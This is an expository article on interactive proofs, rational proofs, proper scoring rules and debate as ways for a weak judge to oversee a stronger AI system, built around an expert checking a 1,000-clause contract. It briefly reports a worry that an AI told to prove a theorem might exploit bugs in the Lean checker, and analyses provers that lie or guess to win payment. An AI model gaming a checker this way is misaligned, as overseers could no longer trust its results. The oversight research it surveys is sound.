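# Rational proofs, debate and other ways for a weak judge to get reliable answers from a stronger system

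## How can a weak checker rely on an answer it cannot work out itself?

Rational proofs, debate and scalable oversight are ways for a weak party to get reliable answers from a much stronger one that it has no particular reason to trust. The weak party may be a person or a small computer program. The strong one may be a remote computer or, in most recent work, an AI system. Theoretical computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1980s under the name *interactive proofs*. AI safety researchers took it up because they expect to train AI systems on tasks too long or too hard for people to judge unaided. They call methods of supervising systems on such tasks *scalable oversight*.

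Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract of 1,000 clauses. An expert can read any one clause and judge whether it is sound, but has time to read only one or a few. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a similar case. Training a model to draft contracts requires someone to tell good drafts from bad, and paying experts to read every draft in full would be far too expensive. Skimming would not be enough, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

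The expert might want to know what share of the clauses is sound, or whether every clause is sound. Sampling works well for the first question. A random sample of a hundred clauses would put the estimate within about ten percentage points of the true share, nineteen times out of twenty, even for a contract of a million clauses. A handful of readings gives a much rougher estimate. Sampling is nearly useless for the second question. If exactly one of a thousand clauses is bad, an expert who reads ten at random will find it one time in a hundred.

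In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of trust in AI models. Average-case trust rests on tests showing that a model is right on 99% of typical inputs. Worst-case trust is about whether a user should believe one particular answer. A model's good record on past contracts is only weak evidence that it is right about clause 612 of this one.

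### Random questions

The standard form of the problem comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. A *prover* with unlimited computing power wants to convince a *verifier* that some claim is true. The verifier can compute only in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The two exchange messages in *rounds*, a round being one question and its answer (some authors count each message separately), and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. A good protocol needs two properties:

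- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, there is a way for an honest prover to get it accepted, always or almost always.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier almost never accepts it, whatever the prover does.

Textbook definitions often require only that the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least two-thirds and a false one with probability at most one-third. This is enough because the verifier can repeat the exchange and take the majority verdict, which quickly reduces both kinds of error.

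The obvious protocol for checking the contract is to read one clause at random and accept the whole contract if that clause has no flaws. This has perfect completeness, because a flawless contract always passes, but very poor soundness. If one of the 1,000 clauses is bad, the contract still passes 999 times in 1,000, and the expert would have to read 667 different clauses to bring that down to one in three.

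Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff added conversation to the older idea of a proof. A conventional proof can be "written down in a book", so its author must answer every possible objection in advance. An interactive proof is the kind a lecturer explains in class, where the listeners can interrupt. The verifier need not trust the prover, or even know who it is, as long as it can trust that its own coin tosses are random.

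*Complexity Theory*, a lecture course by Kreiker (2010), gives a small example in which a prover wants to convince a blind verifier that two socks differ in colour, one red and one yellow. She tells the verifier which sock is red, and the verifier takes one in each hand. While the prover is turned away, the verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks, then asks her which hand holds the red one. If the colours differ, she can look and answer correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and is right half the time. After *k* rounds the verifier has caught a liar with probability 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so a liar has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten rounds. The coin toss must stay hidden from the prover, because if she saw it she could pass whatever the colours were.

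The sock trick works so well because any question the verifier asks could expose the lie. If a contract has one bad clause in a thousand, a question about a single clause has only a one in a thousand chance of finding it. For harder mathematical claims, the solution is to rewrite the claim so that nearly any question could expose a lie anywhere in it.

For example, a prover might claim that the formula "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 (false) or 1 (true). The verifier replaces the formula with the polynomial *x* + *y* − *xy*, which has the same values at 0 and 1 but can also be evaluated at other numbers. Summing the polynomial over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 gives *x* + 1. An honest prover sends that expression, and the verifier checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3. A prover who claims four solutions must send a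 different straight line whose values add up to 4, such as 2*x* + 1. The verifier then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 57, substitutes it for *x* in the polynomial and sums over *y* itself. It gets 58, while the prover's line gives 115. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier would miss the false claim for at most one of the 101 numbers it could pick.

With hundreds of variables the remaining sum is too long for the verifier. It asks the prover to justify the value at 57 in the same manner, one variable per round, until there is nothing left to add up and the verifier can evaluate the polynomial once on its own. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable.)

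Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. Six of these classes matter for what follows.

- P: questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP: questions where every "yes" has a short written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- #P: counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are where NP asks whether there is one.
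- The counting hierarchy: questions that take several layers of counting, where checking each solution may itself require a count, up to some fixed number of layers.
- PSPACE: questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: like NP, except that the written proof may be exponentially long, and so may the time to check it.

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that everything in #P has an interactive proof, a result that Lowd explains in lecture notes. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) extended this result by proving that IP, the class of claims that a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a single prover, is exactly PSPACE. A verifier that could never carry out an exponentially long computation can therefore still check someone else's answer to it. However, the theorem sets no limit on the prover's work, and an honest prover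 may have to do an impossible amount.

### The case that needs no trust

Some claims need no questioning because they come with a proof that can be checked. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

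The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. The checking was quick on a large enough machine. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes and another in about 28 minutes.

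None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks, all of which had passed by 21 November. A day later Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide for human readers, which still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. The checks do not depend on whether Claude is honest, what it was aiming at, or how it came up with the idea.

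We still have to trust two things. The first is the checking program. Lean relies on a small core, the kernel, to accept or reject each proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people began to wonder whether an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had seen no AI do this unasked, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

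The other is the statement, and here people cannot hand the work over so easily. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. By October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in around 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because its formal statement takes a couple of lines on top of Mathlib and people had written it before there was any proof to check, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports.

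### When nobody can write the claim down

Even within mathematics, writing the formal statement can be the hard part. Xena notes that a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib already contains. It is hard to see how anyone would begin to write one for the contract, because whether a clause is sound depends on what the words refer to, what the parties meant and what a court would make of it. Most of what people ask AI systems raises the same problem, such as whether a plan is wise, a summary is fair or advice is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as their central difficulty. The efficient methods from interactive proofs apply only to tasks with a mathematically precise definition, and for most tasks the best available definition of a good answer is that a careful person would judge it good.

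They therefore treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that anyone in the protocol can query but nobody can inspect. In the contract, the query is a clause and the reply is "sound" or "not sound". The verifier may consult the actual expert, at a price, while the provers rely on what they have learned about how experts judge. With an oracle, IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general.

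So the expert needs a substitute for the formal proof. The nearest is an ordinary argument, in which the prover gives reasons for each clause in steps small enough for the expert to judge. Another AI system might help look for mistakes. Judging a step is often easier than finding it. But the argument may well be longer than the contract, and the expert could miss one bad step in it, just as they could miss a bad clause.

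Another option is to pay the prover to tell the truth. The prover states what share of the clauses is sound, say 97%. The expert reads one clause at random and pays according to a scoring rule, a formula under which the prover earns the most on average by stating the true share. This is a simple example of a rational proof. The prover can still lie, so the method relies on the prover wanting the payment and being able to work out which answer earns the most.

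The expert can instead bring in a second prover and have the two debate. Debate is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side wins, the other loses. The first prover says that all 1,000 clauses are sound, and its opponent wins by pointing to one that is not. If the opponent names clause 612, the expert reads only that clause. Reading it is enough to decide whether every clause is sound, provided that the opponent can find a bad clause if there is one and would rather win than cooperate with the first prover.

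## How does a rational proof make the true answer the best-paid one?

The classical theory of interactive proofs allows for an honest prover and a malicious one. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces both with a prover that wants only the highest payment it can get. The paper calls this prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur, following an older convention in the field.

A rational proof starts like an interactive proof. The prover sends an answer and may then exchange further messages with the verifier. At the end, the verifier must compute a payment in polynomial time from the question, the messages and its own coin tosses. The payment must be between zero and a fixed budget. The protocol works if the true answer earns the prover strictly more on average than any other answer.

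The verifier has to write the payment formula without knowing which answer is true. Meteorologists had already faced this problem, because nobody knows the true chance of rain.

### Paying for an honest forecast

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may be right even if the day stays dry. A *scoring rule* sets the forecaster's payment based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if stating a probability the forecaster doesn't believe never raises their average payment, and *strictly proper* if doing so always lowers it. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

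The simplest rule one might try is not proper. It pays the forecaster *p* dollars, where *p* is the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, and says so, earns 70 cents if it rains and 30 cents if it does not, or 58 cents on average. Saying 100% instead earns a dollar if it rains and nothing if it does not, or 70 cents on average, so the forecaster makes more by exaggerating.

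Brier's rule corrects this by taking off an amount that grows with the forecaster's confidence. In the form that Azar and Micali use, the payment is

2*p* − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) + 1.

The part in brackets is ½ for a forecast of 50% and rises to 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. The whole formula simplifies to 2 − 2(1 − *p*)², so the forecaster starts with two dollars and loses twice the square of the distance between *p* and 1.

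To see why the rule is strictly proper, let *s* be the true probability of rain and *q* the stated one. With probability *s* it rains, *p* equals *q*, and the forecaster loses 2(1 − *q*)². Otherwise *p* equals 1 − *q* and the loss is 2*q*². The average payment is therefore

2 − 2[*s*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *s*)*q*²] = 2 − 2*s*(1 − *s*) − 2(*q* − *s*)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *s* and negative otherwise. Stating the true probability is therefore the only way to maximize the expected payment, and any other statement lowers it by 2(*q* − *s*)². *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by setting the derivative to zero. Some versions of the rule, such as the one in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), pay on half this scale, so a misstatement lowers the expected payment by (*q* − *s*)².

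Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that does not depend on the forecast, does not change what the forecaster should say. Azar and Micali use this to add 2 to a version of Brier's rule that pays between −2 and 0, so that the prover never owes money. No added constant could do the same for the other popular rule, which pays the logarithm of *p* and is also strictly proper, because a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened would owe an infinite amount.

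### One number and one test

An assignment sets every variable in a formula to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. The number of satisfying assignments is fixed, but Azar and Micali turned it into a probability by having the verifier pick an assignment at random and test it. If a quarter of all assignments satisfy the formula, the random one has a one-in-four chance of doing so. A prover that states the count is therefore in effect forecasting the result of the verifier's test.

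For a formula with *n* variables, which has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible assignments, the protocol has one round:

1. The prover sends a number *y*, supposedly the count of satisfying assignments.
2. The verifier tosses *n* coins to choose one assignment and works out whether it satisfies the formula.
3. If it does, the verifier sets *p* = *y*/2<sup>*n*</sup>, and if not, *p* = 1 − *y*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. It then pays 2*p* − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) + 1.

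The earlier formula, "*x* or *y*", is satisfied by three of its four assignments. A prover that says three earns 1.625 on average, and one that says four earns 1.50. The interactive proof for the same claim needed polynomials and a round of questions for each variable. In the rational proof, the prover sends only its answer, and the verifier evaluates the formula once, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. An honest prover only has to count the satisfying assignments, though for a long formula that is already an enormous job. Every problem in #P translates into counting satisfying assignments, so the protocol covers the whole class.

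The contract works the same way, with clauses in place of assignments. Suppose 970 of the 1,000 clauses are sound, 30 are bad, and Brier's rule sets the expert's payment in dollars.

| Share the prover reports | Payment if the clause is sound | Payment if the clause is bad | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.5000 | 1.5000 | 1.5000 |
| 0.90 | 1.9800 | 0.3800 | 1.9320 |
| 0.97 | 1.9982 | 0.1182 | 1.9418 |
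| 1.00 | 2.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.9400 |

A prover earns the most on average by reporting the true share, 0.97. If it reports some other share *q*, it loses an average of 2(*q* − 0.97)² dollars. For a claim that every clause is sound (*q* = 1), the loss is $0.0018, or just under a fifth of a cent. Whether so small a loss is enough to deter a false report is a separate question.

Falsely claiming 100% pays slightly more than the honest report when the expert draws a sound clause, which happens in 97 cases out of 100. In the other three, the false claim pays nothing while the honest report still pays about 12 cents, so the false claim earns less on average.

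The numbered steps of the protocol in *Rational Proofs* give the correct formula, but a display printed shortly after them has *p* where it should have 2*p*, and the proof for several rounds repeats the error. Without the factor 2, the rule is no longer proper, because the prover would earn most by reporting a value halfway between the true share and 50%. For this contract, that value is 73.5%.

### The verifier never learns whether the answer was right

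Suppose 30 of a contract's 1,000 clauses are bad, but the prover says that all 1,000 are sound. If the expert draws a sound clause, the expert pays two dollars and wrongly believes the contract is flawless. Drawing a bad clause would refute this claim, but not a claim that 97% or 90% of the clauses are sound. In general, the expert learns about only one clause and has to rely on the prover's word for the rest.

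Azar and Micali state explicitly that the verifier does not check the answer. Their example is the question of whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. The prover sends a count of the satisfying assignments, and the verifier only checks whether that number is at least half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is easy. The verifier trusts the count itself, which would, as far as anyone knows, be far too hard to confirm.

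A rational proof is not sound in the sense that an interactive proof is. A prover that would rather mislead the verifier than earn the most money can do so. The verifier infers that the answer is true by assuming that the prover wants the most money and knows which answer earns it.

A rational proof relies on the prover wanting the highest *average* payment. A prover that disliked risk might move its report towards 50%, which pays 1.50 dollars whichever clause comes up. The payment does not have to be money. Azar and Micali point out that their theorems hold for any process that outputs the answer that maximises the average of the payment formula, for whatever reason.

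The prover must also know the answer. A prover that had not read this contract, but knew that 95% of the clauses in its drafts are usually sound, would do best to report 95%. Its answer would be sincere but wrong and would cost it 0.0008 dollars, and the expert could not tell it from a prover that had read every clause. Azar and Micali avoid this by giving the prover unlimited computing power, although this protocol only requires enough to do the count. They left open whether a verifier can tell a knowledgeable prover from one with limited computing power. Sandroni had earlier shown that an ignorant forecaster can pass, with some probability, any test that a knowledgeable one passes, which gives some reason to doubt that a verifier can.

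### Why the payment has to be random

If the payment involved no chance, the expert would always read the same clause, say clause 1. The prover would then earn the most by reporting 100% if that clause was sound and 0% if it was not, regardless of the other 999 clauses.

More generally, if the verifier tosses no coins, the payment is a score it can compute for any answer, and the prover's task is to find the answer with the highest score. Azar and Micali show that this covers exactly the NP optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Coin tosses extend the range of problems because the prover then maximises its average payment. The verifier needs only one assignment to compute a payment, but the average depends on all 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments, so the prover is maximising a quantity that the verifier could never compute.

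The closest classical relative of the one-round rational proof is the class MA, in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier checks it using coin tosses. Most complexity theorists think the coin tosses add no power, so that MA equals NP. Any claim with an MA proof also has a one-round rational proof, but the reverse is probably false. For example, nobody knows how to write a short proof, in general, that a formula has no satisfying assignments, but a rational prover just reports that the number of satisfying assignments is zero. In the contract example, the corresponding claim is that there are no bad clauses, and the prover says "100%".

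Azar and Micali prove that one-round rational proofs are strictly stronger than MA unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy consists of levels of increasingly hard problems, starting with P and NP. Questions at higher levels alternate between "is there" and "for every", as in "is there a move that wins against every reply?" If the hierarchy collapsed, extra alternations would not make problems any harder beyond some level. One-round rational proofs cover the entire hierarchy because, by Toda's theorem, the answer to a single counting question is enough to solve any problem in it.

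Most researchers doubt that the hierarchy collapses, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, since the hierarchy would collapse to P if they were equal. Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). He believes that the two classes differ, but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

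### Several rounds, and the temptation to lie early

So far the verifier could carry out its one test without help. Suppose instead that a clause counts as sound if it would lead to a fair result in most of 1,000 possible disputes, and that the expert has time to think through only one clause in one dispute. The expert can no longer judge a clause by reading it, because judging even one clause is now a counting problem. The question about the whole contract is therefore one level higher in the counting hierarchy.

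The expert can get the prover to help with the test. The prover first states what share of the clauses is sound. The expert then draws a clause, asks whether it is sound, and after hearing the answer draws one dispute and works through it. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) gives a simpler payment than Brier's rule for a yes-or-no question like this. The prover earns a dollar if its answer matches the result of that one dispute and nothing otherwise, so the majority answer has the higher expected payment as long as the disputes never split exactly evenly. The expert still uses Brier's rule to pay for the overall share, using the prover's answer about the drawn clause as the test result and halving the payment so that it too is at most a dollar.

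When the two payments are combined, the prover can earn more by lying. Suppose the prover has truthfully reported 97%, and the expert draws a clause that would lead to a fair result in only 499 of the 1,000 disputes. "Not sound" is the true answer and earns 50.1 cents on average, while "sound" earns 49.9 cents. But answering "sound" also raises the payment for the overall share from about 6 cents to almost a dollar, so by lying the prover gains 94 cents on that payment and loses only a fifth of a cent on the other. It could earn even more by claiming at the outset that every clause is sound and then answering "sound" for whichever one the expert draws.

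In slides for a talk on their result, Azar and Micali describe the problem as "Merlin may lie today to get better reward tomorrow". They solve it by making later rewards very small. Every payment is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the least that a prover can lose, on average, by answering any one question falsely. The verifier pays the first reward in full, multiplies the second by γ = Δ/(1 + Δ), the third by γ², and so on. All the later rewards together total less than γ + γ² + γ³ + … = Δ. A prover who lies therefore loses at least Δ on average from the current reward and gains less than Δ from later ones, so lying lowers its expected total.

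In the example, the answer about the drawn clause is today's question and the overall share is tomorrow's. A false answer about a clause costs the prover at least 0.2 cents, so Δ is 0.002 and γ is 1/501. Multiplying the 94 cents by γ leaves less than 0.19 cents, so the prover earns more by admitting that the clause is not sound. Since the expert can now rely on that answer, the payment for the overall share works as it did before, though the amounts are much smaller.

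The prover has to state the overall share before the draw, even though the payment for it counts as the later one, because a prover that already knew the drawn clause was sound would forecast 100%. Azar and Micali's written proof first gives each question to a separate prover and asks for the overall count last. Shankar (2023) asks for it first in *Lecture 12*, a set of lecture notes on the paper. Musatov and Potapov also ask for it first, but they use slightly different weights for a yes-or-no question, giving the prover half the reward for the inner exchange, plus Δ/4 if its overall answer agrees with the result. A prover that lies in the inner exchange then loses at least Δ/2 and gains at most Δ/4.

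### How far the rounds reach

The same construction works for any fixed number of layers. Azar and Micali prove that *k* rounds are enough for questions with *k* layers of counting, and that *k* rounds cannot answer questions that need more than 2*k* + 1 layers. They prove the upper limit by working out what a rational prover would do, starting from its last message. Computing the average payment for one possible message takes a layer of counting, and searching for the message with the highest average takes another. Each round therefore adds two layers, and the final decision adds one more. So rational proofs with a constant number of rounds (one that does not grow with the length of the question) can answer exactly the questions in the counting hierarchy.

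Whether *k* rounds correspond to exactly *k* layers of the counting hierarchy is still open. Musatov and Potapov found a reason to think they may not. An ordinary polynomial-time program that can call on any number of *k*-round rational proofs can decide only what a single *k*-round rational proof can. Nobody has shown the same for the layers of the counting hierarchy, so a proof that rounds and layers match exactly would also settle that old question.

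Extra rounds add much less power to classical proofs, where any constant number of rounds is only as powerful as two. Musatov and Potapov show that if rational proofs ever stopped gaining power from an extra round, the counting hierarchy would collapse to a fixed number of layers. Nobody has proved or ruled out such a collapse. *Promises should be taken seriously* (2026) mentions an unproved statement about related classes that would imply it.

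Azar and Micali show that when the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, rational proofs can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as ordinary interactive proofs. For any problem in PSPACE, the prover can answer yes or no and back its answer with an interactive proof of the kind Shamir described, and the verifier pays a dollar if the proof passes. Rational proofs cannot solve anything outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could run through every possible exchange, one after another, and work out the prover's best move at each point. The counting hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, so a long enough interactive proof could settle any question in it without payment. Payment makes the conversation shorter, and when the question is a simple count, the prover only has to send a single number.

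## How strongly must the prover care about its payment?

A prover that sends a false count may lose almost nothing. Under Brier's rule, its average loss is twice the square of the error in the share it reports. For a formula with 50 variables, a count that is wrong by one changes the share by 2<sup>−50</sup>, so the prover loses 2 × 2<sup>−100</sup> dollars, about 1.6 × 10<sup>−30</sup>, out of a payment of up to two dollars. If a contract has exactly one bad clause, a prover that reports "all sound" loses 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> dollars. A one-cent bribe to overlook that clause would be 5,000 times as large as the loss.

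Azar and Micali assumed a prover that prefers any higher average payment, however small the difference. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) measures the difference with a number *u*, called the *utility gap*. If the verifier can pay at most *B*, a prover that gives a wrong answer earns on average at least *B*/*u* less than it could have earned with the right one. The name is confusing, because a smaller utility gap means a stronger guarantee. For a count of *n* items, Brier's rule gives *u* = *n*², which is a million for the contract and 2<sup>100</sup> for the formula.

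The expert can make a lie cost more by multiplying every payment. To make the false report about the contract cost the prover one dollar, the expert would have to multiply them by 500,000. An honest prover would then earn $999,001 on average and a lying one $999,000. To make a lie about the formula cost one dollar, the largest payment would have to be about 10<sup>30</sup> dollars.

A better payment rule would probably not help. *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2014) works out which questions a one-round rational proof can answer if a wrong answer must cost the prover at least $1,000 and the budget can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, such a proof cannot count satisfying assignments. More rounds do help. If the verifier pays a dollar only if an interactive proof passes, a false count costs the prover nearly the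 whole dollar, but the questioning takes about 50 rounds.

### When guessing is cheaper than working

So far the prover's work has been free. Azar instead assumes that each step of a computation costs the prover a dollar. A default answer such as 0 takes no work and may still earn something, so the payment for the right answer must exceed the payment for a wrong one by at least the cost of computing the right answer.

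Suppose reading the contract costs the prover one dollar. If the prover reports its usual figure of 95% without reading it, and the true share is 97%, it saves the dollar and loses only $0.0008. Guessing is therefore rational even for a prover that cares only about money.

In *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, Campanelli and Gennaro (2017) define the prover's profit as its payment minus its costs. To make honest work the most profitable choice, they multiply all payments by the cost of the work divided by the least the prover can lose by giving a wrong answer. For a contract that costs one dollar to read, the multiplier is again 500,000.

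This calculation is for a prover whose answer is always wrong. A prover that guesses well is harder to deter from guessing. If its guess is wrong only one time in a hundred, its guaranteed average loss is a hundred times smaller, so deterring it could take a multiplier a hundred times larger.

### Many contracts at once

No multiplier is large enough if the prover has many contracts to choose from. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) showed that a prover can earn more by giving many fast wrong answers than by giving one slow right answer. A report of 50%, which requires no reading, always earns $1.50. In the time it takes to read one contract and earn at most $2, a prover could report 50% on two others and earn $3. Multiplying every payment by 500,000 doesn't change which strategy earns more. The expert could subtract $1.50 from every payment, but then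 an honest prover would sometimes owe money, and a guess of 95% would still earn nearly as much as the true figure.

Campanelli and Gennaro therefore ask for a stronger property, which they call *sequential composability*. If a prover takes the effort that an honest prover needs for one problem and spreads it over several, it should not be able to earn noticeably more in total than the honest prover earns from that one problem.

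The trouble with Brier's rule is that it pays well for answers that are only roughly right. Campanelli and Gennaro replace it with a fixed payment that the prover either gets in full or not at all. For the contract, their protocol would work like this:

1. The prover says that 970 clauses are sound, 480 in the first half and 490 in the second.
2. The expert checks that the two numbers add up to 970, tosses a coin to choose a half, and asks the prover to split that half's count in the same way.
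3. After about ten rounds only two clauses are left, and the expert reads both.
4. The expert pays the fixed sum if every addition was right and the two clauses match the prover's last answers. Otherwise the expert pays nothing.

If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, so each coin toss has at least an even chance of picking a half with a false count. The expert catches a false total with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. With a payment of two dollars, a lie costs at least 0.2 cents on average, about a thousand times the smallest loss under Brier's rule. However, the expert has to hold a longer conversation and read one more clause.

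The 2017 paper applies the same idea to long computations. The prover states what the computer's memory contained at the end, and then what it contained halfway through. The verifier picks one half at random and asks about the midpoint of that half, continuing until a single step remains, which it checks itself. Campanelli and Gennaro prove that this protocol is sequentially composable, assuming that nobody can produce correct steps of the computation with less work than carrying them out, and that the prover does all its work before the questions start. Without the second assumption, a prover could answer at random until the last question, compute a single step correctly, and almost always collect the payment.

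The verifier could rule out waiting by requiring immediate answers, but over a network, message delays would probably be longer than the time needed to cheat. Alternatively, the prover could commit to every intermediate state in advance. The usual method relies on cryptography, so it assumes that the prover has limited computing power.

For the contract, even the first assumption looks doubtful. Each clause is either sound or not, so guessing is easy. A prover could call every clause sound without reading any of them. With 30 bad clauses, the last two clauses would expose it at most about 6% of the time, and otherwise it would collect the full payment.

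Rational proofs can also be nested, with one proof answering a question that comes up inside another. The verifier then has to shrink the outer payment, as in Azar and Micali's multi-round protocol, so that the prover cannot gain by lying in the inner proof. Campanelli and Gennaro prove that this works in general, but the prover's guaranteed loss from a wrong answer shrinks quickly with each layer. If a wrong answer costs the prover a thousandth of the budget in each of two proofs, their construction guarantees a loss of only about one two-millionth in the combined proof. They therefore allow only a fixed number of layers.

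### What can be proved with a larger penalty

Azar's thesis, which has the same title as a 2013 paper by Azar and Micali, is also about how little work the verifier needs to do. In most of its protocols the verifier runs in *logarithmic time*, which means that doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of steps. The verifier cannot read the whole input, so it reads a few places chosen at random, much as the expert reads one clause. The honest prover does no more work than solving the problem requires.

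Azar identifies exactly what such a verifier can learn with a polynomial budget. With short messages and a fixed number of rounds, it can answer threshold questions, such as whether at least 950 of 1,000 clauses are sound, and questions built from a fixed number of layers of these. If the prover can send one long message, of which the verifier reads only a few bits, the range is much wider and includes every problem that an ordinary polynomial-time program could solve by asking a batch of NP questions at once, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Chen and colleagues show that with a second prover, the long message can be made short.

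In all these protocols *u* still grows with the length of the input. Chen and colleagues wanted a loss that stays the same however long the input is. This is hard to achieve when the verifier cannot read the whole input, so they let it do so but gave it very little memory and few coin tosses.

Their protocol starts with a single NP question, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. The prover earns ½ for answering "no". If it answers "yes", it must send a proof, and it earns 1 if the proof passes the verifier's check and 0 if it fails. If the true answer is "yes", the prover loses ½ by answering "no". If the true answer is "no", a false proof passes at most a third of the time, so the prover loses at least ⅙ on average by answering "yes".

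Whether the contract has a bad clause is a question of this kind, because the prover can prove a "yes" by naming the clause. Suppose the expert pays 50 cents for the answer "all sound", a dollar for naming a bad clause, and nothing for naming a sound one. If clause 612 is the only bad one, the prover loses 50 cents by answering "all sound" instead of naming it. That is 250,000 times the loss under Brier's rule, which pays for reporting the share of bad clauses accurately, and a single clause hardly affects that share. The expert still reads at most one clause.

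However, a large utility gap does little to solve the problem of the lazy prover. A prover can say "all sound" about every contract without reading any and earn 50 cents each time. If only one contract in a hundred has a bad clause, a careful search raises the prover's average payment by half a cent. The utility gap is the loss from a wrong answer to a particular question, which can be large even when finding the answer is hardly worth the effort.

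To handle several NP questions, Chen and colleagues average the payments and penalize the prover if its final answer does not follow from its other answers. With *k* questions, a lie about one of them costs the prover at least 1/(6*k*). They prove that, for one-round proofs with this kind of verifier, the number of NP questions allowed matches the utility gap *u* up to constant factors.

The proof also shows why a strong guarantee limits what can be proved. We can divide the possible average payments into 2*u* bands and ask two questions about each: whether some message from the prover would earn an average payment in that band, and whether such a message could carry the answer "yes". These are NP questions because the protocol uses so little randomness. A wrong answer loses more than the width of a band, so every message in the highest occupied band carries the right answer. About 4*u* NP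 questions are therefore enough to replace the rational proof.

In 2014, Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald took a different approach by introducing *rational arguments*, which only have to deter provers with limited computing power. (In cryptography, an "argument" is a proof that is reliable only against such provers.) *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) describes the protocol behind them, which works through layers of threshold questions. The prover states the final result, and the verifier picks one of the inputs to the last threshold question at random and asks for its value. The verifier uses that value to score the first answer, then moves down a layer and repeats this until it reaches the original input. Later answers carry more weight, for the same reason as in nested proofs.

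This version of the protocol needs a round for every layer. Guo and co-authors cut this to one round for circuits of logarithmic depth by assuming that the prover has limited computing power. In 2016 they extended one-round rational arguments to every problem in P, with a verifier that still reads only part of the input.

### From payments to verdicts

Rational proofs end in a payment and classical ones in a decision to accept or reject. Chen and colleagues show how to get from one to the other:

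1. Scale the payments so that they all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each payment with a lottery that pays either 1 or 0, where the chance of winning is the original payment, rounded up slightly. If *u* is 4, the verifier tosses three extra coins, which have eight equally likely results. A payment of 0.6 becomes a 5 in 8 chance of winning 1.
3. Treat a payment of 1 as "accept" and a payment of 0 as "reject", and ignore the prover's stated answer. The probability of acceptance is then the same as the average payment.
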